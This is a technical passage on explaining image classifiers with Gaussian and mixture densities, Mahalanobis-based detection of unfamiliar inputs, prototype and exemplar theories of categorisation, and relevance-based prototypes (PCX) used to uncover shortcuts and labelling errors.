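Lee and colleagues tested the idea on trained image networks. They ran the training images through each network, averaged the last embeddings of each true class, and computed one covariance matrix for all classes. They then assigned each test image to the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance. This method matched the accuracy of the network's own softmax layer even on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and where the network was right on 78 per cent of the images. At that accuracy, the two could still disagree on up to 43 per cent of the images.

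Their main purpose was to detect inputs unlike the training data, by rejecting any image too far from the nearest class. In one test, the researchers gave photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, and set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Using the distance in the last embedding, they detected 54.5 per cent of the house numbers, compared with 32.5 per cent using the network's highest softmax probability and 86.6 per cent using ODIN, a method that rescales the softmax and slightly alters the image first.

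The researchers raised the figure to 96.4 per cent by altering each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class and by combining distances from several layers. They tuned both steps on a sample that included house numbers. When they tuned them on artificially perturbed images instead, detection fell to 75.8 per cent. Someone who fits plain Gaussians to the last embedding for an explanation should therefore expect a detection rate closer to 54.5 per cent than to 96.4. The full method also did well at detecting images that an attacker had altered to fool the network.

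In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) asked why the method worked when its assumption that all classes share a covariance seemed implausible. A softmax layer scores embeddings largely by their direction, so each class tends to stretch out from the origin in its own direction, and classes stretched in different directions have different covariances. They split the 512 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 network's last embedding into the nine principal components with the most variance and the other 503. A linear classifier was 94.1 per cent accurate using only the first nine, the same as with all 512, and 20.5 per cent accurate using only the other 503.

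The order reversed for detecting house numbers. The probability that an ordinary image scored as more normal than a house number was 0.94 with the 503 minor components and 0.88 with the nine major ones. A single Gaussian fitted to all the images without class labels also reached 0.94. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so a small deviation in a direction where the training data barely vary can make an input look very unusual, even if that direction has almost no effect on the predicted class.

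This matters less for the likelihood ratio. With a shared covariance, any independent direction in which the class means coincide cancels out of the ratio. If each class has its own covariance, those directions remain in the ratio, and differences in spread that the classifier ignores can determine the result.

When Müller and Hein examined the Gaussian assumption in larger networks, they found heavy tails in several of them, in addition to the variation in embedding length already described. Examples far from their class mean were much more common than a Gaussian allows. In the SwinV2 network, short embeddings looked typical whatever the image showed, so the distance often failed to flag blank or single-colour images, which tend to produce short embeddings. SwinV2 failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, but none after the researchers divided each embedding by its length. Over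 44 networks, the same step lowered the average share of foreign images that passed as normal from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent, a useful gain that still leaves about a third undetected.

### Classes with different spreads

Let A be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and B normal with mean 3 and variance 9. An input at −4 is 4 away from the centre of A and 7 away from the centre of B. But B's standard deviation is 3, so the input is 4 standard deviations from A and only 2.3 from B. Leaving out the constant that both share, the log-likelihoods are

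A: −16/2 = −8

B: −49/18 − log 3 = −2.72 − 1.10 = −3.82

The input is about 65 times as likely under B, although it is nearer to the centre of A. The log 3 term penalises B for spreading its probability more thinly, but it is too small to change the result.

*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) cites an everyday example from psychology. Watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway in size between a typical watermelon and a typical basketball is more likely to be a watermelon.

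For the two classes above, the log-likelihood ratio at any z is

1.60 − z/3 − (4/9)z²

The squared term no longer cancels. The ratio is positive only between about −2.3 and 1.6, so A occupies an interval with B on both sides. A linear final layer cannot produce such an interval along a single axis, because its score difference changes sign only once. If the target classifier assigns everything below 1.6 to A, the explanation model gives a different label to every input below −2.3.

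The explanation would also look odd. At −4, it would be that the input resembles the B examples more, illustrated with B photographs from around 3 next to A photographs that look closer to the input. The calculation is correct for these densities, but "resembles" is the wrong word for it. It would be more accurate to say that the input is too unusual for A, whereas B varies enough to include it.

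Small differences in spread add up over many dimensions. If classes A and B have the same centre and 512 independent coordinates, but the standard deviation is 10 per cent larger in B, an average member of A has a log-likelihood ratio of 4.4 in favour of A, or odds of about 80 to 1. The prototypes at the two centres would still be the same picture. When z is the last embedding and the classifier's final layer is linear, a shared covariance is the better starting point. Separate covariances are worth using if they increase agreement with the classifier on held-out inputs.

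### Relative likelihood and typicality

An input can have an extreme ratio even when neither class fits, as the one at −6 did in the earlier example. With means 0 and 3 and both variances 1 again, an input at 12 is about 48 trillion times as likely under B as under A, although it lies nine standard deviations from the centre of B. Moving it further out raises the probability that the explanation model assigns to B.

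A user needs a second number for typicality, but the density is hard to interpret because it depends on the units. Multiplying every coordinate of a 512-dimensional embedding by 10 divides the density by 10 to the power 512 without changing how typical any input is. The Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the units. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the fact that the squared distances of a Gaussian class's members follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. The analyst can use this distribution to calculate what share of the class lies at least as far from the centre as the input does.

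| Input z | Log-likelihood ratio, A over B | Posterior of the favoured class | Share of that class at least as far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | A, 99 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | A, 71 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0 | neither, 50 per cent each | 13 per cent of either class |
| 12 | −31.5 | B, almost 100 per cent | less than one in a billion billion |

The inputs at 1.5 and 12 show why a report should include both numbers. The input at 1.5 is fairly typical of both classes, and the model gives them about equal probability. At 12 the model gives nearly all the probability to B, but the prototypes would be examples from around 3, which look nothing like the input.

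Only the ratio has the same form as the classifier's own calculation. Typicality also depends on zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which grows as an input moves away from all the classes. This term cancels from the ratio when the classes share a covariance, and a softmax layer has no equivalent. A low typicality is therefore a warning from the explanation model, and the report should not present it as the classifier's uncertainty.

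Real embeddings have heavy tails, so the chi-square figure will make too many inputs look atypical. It is safer to hold out some examples of each class and report where the new input's distance ranks among theirs. With 1,000 such examples, the analyst can report that the input lies further out than all of them, but cannot meaningfully estimate probabilities below one in a thousand.

An unusually small distance can be a warning too. In 512 dimensions, the squared distances of a Gaussian class's members from its mean average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so nearly all fall between about 450 and 580. The density is highest at the mean, where the distance is zero, but almost no members lie near it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in some density models of whole images,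 which give abnormal images a higher likelihood than normal ones.

Some recent detectors use the distances to all the classes. *MahaVar* (2026), which keeps the Gaussian model with a shared covariance, is based on the observation that an input's distance to its nearest class tends to be much smaller than its distances to the others. The size of this gap helps separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, adding information beyond the smallest distance alone.

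### Why ratios become overconfident in many dimensions

Log-likelihood ratios add up over independent coordinates, so a model with hundreds of coordinates can reach enormous odds from small differences in each one. If the coordinates are independent and the densities are right, the odds are justified. In practice, three kinds of error inflate them.

One is counting the same evidence repeatedly. The input at 1.2 has a ratio of 0.9, which gives A a probability of 71 per cent. If the embedding contains that measurement ten times and the analyst uses a diagonal covariance matrix, which treats the coordinates as independent, the ratio becomes 9. The probability then rises to 99.99 per cent, although the copies add no information about the input. Many coordinates in a neural embedding are correlated, though they are rarely exact copies.

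Estimated means cause another error. Suppose A and B have exactly the same distribution in 512 dimensions, and the analyst estimates each mean from 30 examples. The two estimates will differ by chance, with an expected squared Mahalanobis distance of 2 × 512/30, or about 34, so the classes appear to be nearly six standard deviations apart. For new inputs, the log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of almost six, so in about half of cases the explanation model would give odds of 50 to 1 or more for one class over the other. This happens even when the covariance is known exactly, and estimating it from few examples makes the error worse.

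The shape of the Gaussian is a third source. Its log density falls with the square of the distance, so one large deviation can dominate the sum. In a network with heavy tails, large deviations are fairly common and should get less weight.

A simple correction is to divide the log-odds by a positive constant, chosen using inputs not used for fitting. The target classifier should then choose a class in about 70 per cent of the cases where the model gives that class a probability of 70 per cent. The division doesn't change which class is most probable or how inputs are ranked, so an input whose ratio comes mostly from chance differences will still rank too high.

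### Prototype and exemplar theories

The choice between one centre and many has a long history in psychology. Prototype theories hold that people compare new things with a remembered summary of a category, such as its average member, while exemplar theories hold that people compare them with all the individual members they remember. *Categorization as probability density estimation* (Ashby and Alfonso-Reese, 1995) showed that both can be read as ways of estimating p(z|c).

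Prototype models correspond to parametric estimation, in which the density has a fixed form and the examples only determine a few parameters, such as the mean of a Gaussian. Most exemplar models correspond to nonparametric estimation, usually with a kernel density. This puts a small Gaussian, the kernel, on every stored example xᵢ and averages them:

p(z|c) = (1/n_c) × [N(z; x₁, h²I) + N(z; x₂, h²I) + …]

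Here N(z; x, h²I) is a Gaussian at x with variance h² in every direction, n_c is the number of examples in the class, and h is the bandwidth, which sets how far each example's influence reaches. A small bandwidth produces a separate bump at each example, and a large one merges the bumps into one. In *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) place mixtures between using one centre per class and using every example as a centre, since a mixture is a weighted sum of several parametric densities.

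Exemplar models traditionally add up the similarities without dividing by n_c, the number of stored examples in the class. The sum therefore equals the kernel density multiplied by n_c. When the stored examples reflect how common the classes are, n_c is proportional to an estimate of the prior, so an analyst who uses the sum has included the prior, perhaps without noticing. A class can also win because it has more stored examples.

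Kernel densities are useful for explanation because each stored example contributes a definite share of the likelihood, so the user can see which examples produced it. With a single Gaussian, every example contributes equally to the mean, and the photograph nearest the mean only illustrates it.

But in many dimensions the shares become very uneven. If two stored examples are at squared distances of 1,000 and 1,020 from the input and the bandwidth is 1, the closer one contributes about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as much as the other, although their distances differ by only about 1 per cent. The likelihood then depends almost entirely on the nearest example in each class, and a slightly different training set could change the explanation completely. A larger bandwidth reduces this sensitivity but loses detail.

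The analyst can also store fewer examples. Zubek and Kuncheva describe two old methods for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the most similar stored example. Hart's condensing method starts with one example and adds any that the stored set misclassifies, so it tends to keep examples close to the boundary. Wilson's editing method deletes examples whose neighbours mostly belong to another class, leaving those deep inside their own class. If the analyst replaces the true labels with the target classifier's predictions, condensing yields a subset whose nearest-neighbour predictions match the classifier's on all the original examples. The condensed examples help show where the classifier's prediction changes, but they are poor illustrations of a typical class member.

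### Tests against human judgements

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, compared prototype and exemplar models of how people categorize images. They collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 50 per image. The images are small and blurry, so people often disagreed, which gave the researchers graded targets such as 60 per cent dog and 40 per cent cat. They represented the images in five ways, including raw pixels and the final embeddings of two trained classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet. For each representation, they fitted several models of each type to part of the judgements and tested them on the rest.

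The representation mattered much more than the kind of model. Both prototype and exemplar models predicted human choices well with the embeddings of the trained classifiers and poorly with the other representations. Prototype models with adjustable variances did about as well as exemplar models, which was surprising because exemplar models had mostly done better in laboratory experiments with simple artificial shapes. An earlier version, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019), reported that prototypes outperformed exemplars.

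In the 2019 version, the simplest prototype model, which used ordinary distance to the class averages, did worse than the networks' softmax outputs. The better models could give each dimension its own weight, which amounts to fitting a diagonal covariance. In the published study, the best prototype model also predicted people's second most common answer 3 percentage points more often than the softmax output did.

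Prototypes may have done so well for two reasons. The researchers point out that AlexNet and DenseNet learned their embeddings in order to separate the classes with linear boundaries, which suits a model with one centre per class. However, prototypes also kept up with exemplars on raw pixels, which are not learned. The researchers' simulations suggest that the number of dimensions matters too. For complicated categories in few dimensions, exemplar models gained a growing advantage as the number of examples increased. In many dimensions, both models did equally well once there were enough examples, because there were many more ways to separate the categories with a linear boundary.

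In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) replaced the final layer of an image network with a set of centres and trained the centres and the embedding together. They trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and used the human judgements only for testing. The results below are averages over ten runs. The error measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and people's choices, so lower is better.

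| Final layer | All-CNN: accuracy, per cent | All-CNN: error against people | ResNet: accuracy, per cent | ResNet: error against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 92.3 | 0.78 | 90.3 | 0.88 |
| One centre per class | 92.3 | 0.55 | 90.3 | 0.72 |
| Several centres | 92.5 | 0.45 | 90.4 | 0.72 |
| As many centres as examples | 92.1 | 0.57 | 90.2 | 0.74 |

All the centre-based layers matched people better than the softmax layer did, with almost no change in accuracy. Using several centres per class was clearly best in All-CNN but no better than using one in ResNet, so the evidence for mixtures comes from only one of the two networks. When Singh and colleagues varied the number of centres in All-CNN from 2 to 5,000 per class, accuracy was highest at about 25 and the match with people was closest at about 10.

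Neither study measured how well centres describe an existing classifier, though they do suggest that prototypes are a natural way to present categories to people. But the softmax and one-centre versions of All-CNN had the same accuracy and differed greatly in how closely they matched people's judgements, so a density can come closer to human judgement by departing from the classifier it is supposed to explain. Battleday and colleagues' fitting method could still be useful if an analyst adjusted the weight of each dimension to match the classifier's outputs instead of people's choices.

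### Mixtures and k-means

A class can have several distinct forms. Suppose half of the A examples cluster around −3 and half around 3, while B clusters around 0. Both classes have mean 0, so fitting one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance gives a log-likelihood ratio of zero everywhere. The prototype for A would be the real example nearest to 0, which is the A example most like B. If A is instead modelled as a mixture with two centres, and every cluster has variance 1, an input at 3 is about 45 times as likely under A as under B, and the user sees an example of each form.

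The density of a mixture with K components is

p(z|c) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K)

where the weights π₁ to π_K add up to one. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps. It calculates how likely each example is to have come from each component, and then moves each component's mean to the average of all the examples, weighted by those probabilities. It updates the covariances and the weights in the same way.

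K-means is the limiting case of a Gaussian mixture whose components have equal weights and the same variance σ² in every direction, as σ² shrinks towards zero. Suppose a class has centres at 0 and 3 and an example at 1.2. With σ = 1, the example belongs to the first centre with probability 71 per cent and to the second with probability 29 per cent. With σ = 0.5 the split is 97 to 3, and with σ = 0.1 the second probability is negligible. In the limit, fitting the mixture consists of the two steps of k-means: assigning each example entirely to its nearest centre, and moving each centre to the plain average of its own examples.

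The likelihood simplifies in the same way. As σ² shrinks, −2σ² log p(z|c) approaches the squared distance to the nearest centre of class c, so the most likely class becomes the one with the nearest centre. KMEx, the centroid method in the previous section, uses this rule. Its explanations are clear because a single prototype determines each decision. But the rule has no measure of spread, so it gives no way to judge how typical an example is, and it puts the boundary between two clusters midway between their centres even when one cluster is tighter than the other. An analyst can fix both problems by fitting a Gaussian to each group that k-means finds.

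Mixtures with full covariances are hard to fit to large networks. Müller and Hein note that attempts to use them to detect foreign inputs at the scale of ImageNet, with its thousand classes, had not succeeded without changing how the network was trained. Dreyer and colleagues fit mixtures to relevance scores instead of embeddings.

### The number of centres

The fit to the training examples cannot determine K, because the best achievable fit never gets worse when the analyst adds a centre. With one centre per example and no lower limit on the variance, the likelihood can grow without bound. One remedy is to measure the likelihood of examples left out of the fitting. Another is a penalty for complexity, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

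AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

The analyst chooses the K with the lowest value. In 512 dimensions, an extra centre with a fixed spread adds 512 coordinates and a weight, so it has to raise the total log-likelihood by more than 513 to be worthwhile. If the centre also has its own full covariance, it adds another 131,328 parameters.

Both criteria reward a good description of the examples, but for an explanation, agreement with the target classifier on held-out inputs is a more relevant measure. The analyst can try several values of K and keep the smallest whose agreement is about as high as the best. Singh and colleagues found that about 25 centres were best for predicting labels and about 10 for predicting people's responses, but there is no reason to expect either number to be best for predicting a particular classifier.

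At the last embedding, the best number of centres per class may well be one. Gaussians with a shared covariance already have flat boundaries like those of the final layer, and extra centres can bend the boundaries away from that shape. Extra centres still help to show the variety within a class, so the analyst may prefer to assign classes using one Gaussian per class and use k-means within each class only to select the pictures. The analyst should then report that the likelihood comes from the single Gaussian.

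K-means can also find different centres from different random starts. If the prototypes change noticeably between runs while agreement stays the same, the user is seeing one of several equally good sets, and a smaller K is usually more stable. The number of examples also limits K. With 30 photographs per bird species and ten centres, each centre averages only about three photographs, so its position depends heavily on which photographs are in the training set.

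## Mixtures fitted to what the model uses: prototypical concept-based explanations

An embedding records which features a network has detected in an input, including features that don't affect its decision. To reduce the influence of those features, Dreyer and colleagues fit their densities to relevance scores, which measure how much each internal unit contributed to a given output. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), gives each class a Gaussian mixture and shows example images for every component. It can also list the features on which a new prediction relied more or less than usual.

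### Activation and relevance

Suppose the last embedding has three units, with activations 4, 1 and 2 for some input. The final layer weights them by 0, 3 and 1 to score class A, and by 1, 0 and −1 to score class B. At this layer, a unit's relevance for a class is its activation times its weight.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 | 2 | |
| Relevance for A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
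| Relevance for B | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The network chooses A, since 5 is more than 2. Unit 1 is the most active but contributes nothing to the score for A. An unusual value for unit 1 could make the input a poor match for A under a density fitted to activations, but it would not affect the match under a density fitted to the relevances for A.

Units in earlier layers affect the score only through the layers that follow, so their relevance is harder to calculate. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method for this, usually called LRP. It starts from the score of one class and works backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

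R_i = sum over j of [q_ij / (q_1j + q_2j + …)] × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j in the later layer, and q_ij is the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j. In the example, unit 2 has activation 1 and relevance 3 for A. If two earlier units contributed 3 and −2 to that activation, they receive relevances of 9 and −6, which again add up to 3. A negative relevance means the unit counted against the class. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that, leaving aside constant terms, the relevances in every layer add up to the score of the chosen class. The analyst can repeat the calculation for any other class.

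LRP has several variants. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which could otherwise be close to zero. The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions, so in the earlier example it would give the first unit all 3 points of relevance and the second none. A common combination uses the z⁺-rule in convolutional layers and the ε-rule in the others.

Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that in such networks LRP gives the same result as multiplying each activation by its gradient, the rate at which the class score changes with that activation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this equivalence for the ε-rule with ε set to zero, and notes that the gradient version needs no division and therefore no stabilising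 constant. Relevance is then roughly how much the score would fall if the unit were switched off, assuming the gradient stayed the same. Activation has no such connection to the score, so relevance is closer to the decision.

### From relevance vectors to prototypes

PCX turns these scores into an explanation in six steps. The class here is flamingo.

1. Run the trained network on the training images of flamingos.
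2. For each image, propagate the flamingo score back to a chosen layer. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which has a value at every position in the image, and PCX adds up each channel's relevance over all positions. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, has 512 channels, so each image yields 512 numbers.
3. Divide the numbers by the sum of their absolute values, so that each one can be read as a percentage of the total.
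4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the flamingo vectors, and do the same for every other class.
5. Treat the mean of each component as a prototype, and show the training images closest to it.
6. For a new image, calculate the relevance vector for the predicted class and evaluate the densities there. The log-likelihood under a whole mixture measures the match with a class, and the log-likelihood under one component measures the match with a prototype.

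The flamingo prototypes include birds standing in water, groups of birds and close-ups of heads. Lapuschkin (2024), a co-author of PCX, describes a prototype as a typical combination of concepts used by the model, not a part of an image. A concept here is whatever a channel responds to. The analyst names it after looking at the training images for which the channel was most relevant. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) provides the method for making the accompanying heatmaps, which restricts the backward pass to one channel and continues it to the pixels.

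In step 6, the most likely prototype may not belong to the most likely class. Suppose class A has two components with equal weights, and an input has density 0.4 under the first and almost zero under the second. The mixture density for A is then about 0.2. If class B has a single component with density 0.3, the most likely class is B, but the most likely prototype belongs to A. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the class first and then the most likely prototype within it.

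### Overused and underused concepts

Subtracting a prototype's mean from the new relevance vector shows how the prediction differs from the typical case. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate this with a flamingo photograph that the network classified correctly but that had a slightly lower likelihood than usual.

| Concept | Share of relevance in the new image, per cent | Share in the prototype, per cent | Difference |
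|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 4.6 | 4.3 | +0.3 |
| Water | 4.3 | 2.3 | +2.0 |
| Red colour | 1.3 | 4.3 | −3.0 |

The network relied on feathers about as much as usual for flamingos, on water more and on red colour less. A heatmap for this image alone would show that water mattered, but not whether this was normal. It also could not show that the network would normally have used redness that is missing here, which the comparison does show.

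The shares are percentages of a fixed total, so a fall in one raises the others even if their raw relevance stays the same. The effect is small here, since reducing red from 4.3 to 1.3 per cent would by itself raise water only from 2.3 to about 2.4 per cent. Most of water's increase to 4.3 per cent is therefore real. The three concepts together account for only about 10 per cent of the relevance in the new image. The rest is spread over other channels, which a short list leaves out.

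A concept with a small difference can lower the likelihood more than one with a large difference. If the share for water had a standard deviation of 2 points among flamingo images and the share for feathers one of 0.1, the differences of 2.0 and 0.3 would add 1 and 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, so feathers would account for most of the unusualness. Dreyer and colleagues show how to split the distance into terms for single concepts and for pairs, which can reveal an unusual combination of concepts that are each normal on their own. A user who wants to know why PCX flagged an image needs these terms as well as the raw differences.

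### The class enters the calculation twice

Using relevance makes the method circular, because the analyst has to choose a class before calculating relevance. PCX calculates a new image's vector for the class that the network predicted and then uses the mixtures to find the most likely class, so the vector already depends on the answer that the mixtures are supposed to recover.

In the three-unit example, the normalised vector for A is (0, 0.6, 0.4). If the activation of unit 1 rose from 4 to 40, the score for B would rise from 2 to 38 and the network would switch to B. But the vector for A would stay the same, because unit 1 has no weight in the score for A. An analyst who calculated relevance for A would still find a typical A vector, even though the network now strongly favours B.

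If the most likely class under the mixtures matches the network's prediction, this is therefore weak evidence that the mixtures describe the network well. One check is to calculate the vector for a class the network rejected. If the mixtures then favour the rejected class, they are mostly detecting which output the analyst chose.

The comparison between classes also loses its usual meaning. The density for A describes contributions to the score for A, and the density for B describes contributions to the score for B. The difference between their log-likelihoods is therefore not a proper log-likelihood ratio, which requires both densities to describe the same quantity. For two classes, the analyst could instead use each unit's contribution to the difference between the scores. In the original example these contributions are −4, 3 and 4, which add up to A's lead of 3. If the analyst calculates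 these contributions for the examples of both classes and fits both densities to them, the ratio has its usual meaning again. The contributions also include unit 1, the strongest evidence for B, which the relevances for A omit. Boubekki and Clemmensen make the related objection that methods that propagate the signal of a single class leave parts of the input unexplained.

The circularity does little harm when the user only wants to know whether a flamingo prediction is typical of flamingo predictions, because the class is already given. Most of the successful uses of PCX are of this kind.

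### Tests of relevance against activation

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance with activation in three networks trained on ImageNet. They used five measures and averaged the results over the layers of each network.

To test faithfulness, they switched off channels one after another, starting with those most relevant in the nearest prototype, and measured how far the class score fell. Such deletion tests have general weaknesses. To test stability, they fitted five prototypes to different subsets of the data and measured how similar the resulting sets of prototypes were. A prototype is sparser, and so easier to read, when a few channels have most of the relevance.

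Coverage is the share of held-out images that PCX assigns to the correct class, out of eight classes from the same animal family, such as terriers or snakes. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent. To test outlier detection, the researchers added images from five other classes of the family and checked whether these images had lower likelihoods. In the outlier test, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

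The table compares relevance under the ε-rule with each channel's maximum activation. Higher is better for every measure.

| Measure | VGG-16: relevance | VGG-16: activation | ResNet-18: relevance | ResNet-18: activation | EfficientNet-B0: relevance | EfficientNet-B0: activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7 | 99.3 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 99.1 |
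| Sparseness | 37.1 | 7.1 | 36.6 | 4.9 | 37.0 | 9.8 |
| Coverage | 56.4 | 27.5 | 66.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 | 54.3 | 78.8 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 57.3 |

Relevance did much better on coverage and outlier detection, but some of this advantage probably comes from the circularity. A relevance vector, unlike an activation vector, carries information about the output it was calculated for. A fairer test would give both methods the same information about the class.

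The gains in faithfulness are modest. For VGG-16 the difference is 0.3, or about three standard errors. Activation has higher stability, but its low sparseness shows that its prototypes are nearly uniform, and such vectors resemble one another whatever data they come from.

The choice of relevance rule also matters. Multiplying activations by gradients gave almost the same coverage as the ε-rule in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 (56.2 and 66.3 per cent), as expected in theory for ReLU networks. In EfficientNet, which uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, switching from the ε-rule to this method reduced coverage from 71.3 to 50.8 per cent. The composite rule produced more stable prototypes in all three networks but lower coverage (42.3, 56.5 and 50.2 per cent).

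Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, also got better results from the ε-rule when they deleted and inserted channels, and found that ordering channels by activation was only slightly better than ordering them at random. But they note that the z⁺-rule does better in tests based on the known location of objects. Two analysts could therefore make different prototypes from the same network and each cite a test to support their choice.

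None of the five measures is agreement with the network. Coverage comes closest, but it involves only eight classes at a time.

### Mixtures, k-means and the number of prototypes

Mixtures did slightly better than k-means with ordinary distance. Coverage in the three networks rose from 55.7, 62.8 and 66.9 per cent with k-means to 56.4, 66.5 and 71.3 per cent with mixtures. Outlier detection rose from 69.0, 76.7 and 77.6 to 70.9, 78.8 and 82.8.

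To find the reason, Dreyer and colleagues also tried using only the means of the mixtures, with ordinary distance. Outlier detection was then about as good as with k-means (69.0, 77.0 and 77.7), so nearly all of its gain came from the covariances. The improved means accounted for part of the gain in coverage. Someone who only wants pictures of the main groups can reasonably use k-means, while a typicality score benefits from the covariances, especially when there are few prototypes.

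Adding prototypes improved coverage, outlier detection and sparseness but made the prototypes less stable. It did not significantly raise the overall faithfulness score, although a closer prototype should describe an individual image better. Faithfulness rose with the number of prototypes when the researchers removed only the most relevant 10 per cent of channels. A specific prototype seems to be better at identifying the few most important channels for an image, while a general one seems to be better at ranking the rest. An explanation usually lists only a few concepts, so the score from the 10 per cent test is more useful here.

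The pictures also change with the number of prototypes. With one prototype for the class "fireboat", the user sees boats spraying water. With two or four, boats that are not spraying get a prototype of their own. Lapuschkin suggests tracking how images move between prototypes as more prototypes are added, which reveals a hierarchy of subgroups within the class.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether a low likelihood for the predicted class identifies images from outside the training distribution. They gave the networks photographs from unrelated collections, such as textures and indoor scenes, and scored each method by the probability that it ranks an image from the training distribution as more normal than an unrelated one. The figures below give this probability as a percentage, averaged over three networks and four unrelated collections.

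| Method | Bird species (CUB-200) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX with log-likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX with ordinary distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Energy | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Highest softmax probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX was best on the bird networks, and the Energy method, which combines the scores of all the classes into one number, was slightly better on the other two. PCX's lead over Energy on birds came largely from EfficientNet, where Energy averaged only 71 per cent. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the lead was about 3 points.

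Some of PCX's apparent large advantage over the Mahalanobis distance may come from scaling rather than from using relevances instead of activations. Both methods used the last convolutional layer, but the Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance in some cases, scoring 16.9 per cent for VGG-16 on one collection of scenes. Müller and Hein found that variation in embedding length can cause this kind of failure. PCX removes differences in overall size when it converts relevances to percentages, and an analyst could scale activations in the same way.

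The researchers used one Gaussian per class in this experiment, so these results are not evidence for mixtures either. CUB-200 also has too few images per species to estimate full covariances, and the version with ordinary distance, which needs none, came within a point of the best result. Dreyer and colleagues list unstable covariances with few examples as a limitation of PCX.

### Shortcuts and labelling errors

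PCX has been most useful for finding problems in the training data and in what networks learned from it. In the ImageNet class "carton", the most relevant concept for VGG-16's prototype was a grey watermark of Chinese characters that covers many of the photographs. The network had learned to use the watermark as evidence of a carton. In a separate cluster of unusual images, which showed cats sitting in cartons, the network used cat features to predict "carton" with high confidence. When the class was modelled with eight prototypes, one of them represented the cat images.

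Other prototypes showed dogs with tennis balls and white wolves behind fences. Several revealed mislabeled images. The class "tiger cat", meant for a kind of domestic cat, contained tigers, and "lacewing" contained Leopard Lacewing butterflies, which are a different insect. For "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, one prototype showed men in uniform whose heads were outside the picture. Random cropping during training had removed the helmet, so the network learned to rely on the uniform.

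The watermark was part of a typical carton prediction, so a new photograph with the watermark would not trigger a warning based on low likelihood, and the explanation would reassure the user. A similar problem arose with foreign images. VGG-16 classified a blurry indoor scene as "Windsor tie", and PCX rated the prediction as normal because many training photographs of ties were also blurry. The prototypes did show why the check had failed. Someone therefore has to inspect the prototypes before using typicality to approve predictions.

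A prediction can have low typicality and still be correct. Correct predictions with unusually low likelihoods included an ostrich behind a fence and a stuffed eagle hanging in a room. For the ostrich, the comparison with the prototype showed high relevance for a fence concept that the prototype lacked, while concepts for head shape were missing. A user could see from this why the prediction was unusual, but would still have to look at the photograph to judge whether it was correct.

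### Medical and disaster images

PCX follows an older technique called SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the input. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) demonstrates SpRAy on coloured handwritten digits, where heatmaps for decisions based on colour form one cluster and those for decisions based on shape form another. Pixel heatmaps cluster well only when the shortcut appears in roughly the same place in each image. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) found that clustering heatmaps left skin photographs containing a ruler scattered, while clustering the relevances of internal units grouped them together.

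Pahde and colleagues also planted artefacts in medical data to test PCX against a known answer. In one case they added static noise to half of the heart recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle. A network trained on these recordings learned to use the noise. When the researchers added it to every test recording, the false-alarm rate for this condition rose from 0 to 43 per cent. One PCX prototype clearly represented the noise, and it covered 50 per cent of the test recordings for the condition, the same share that the researchers had altered. SpRAy also grouped the altered recordings, but they did not look like outliers because half of the class had the same noise.

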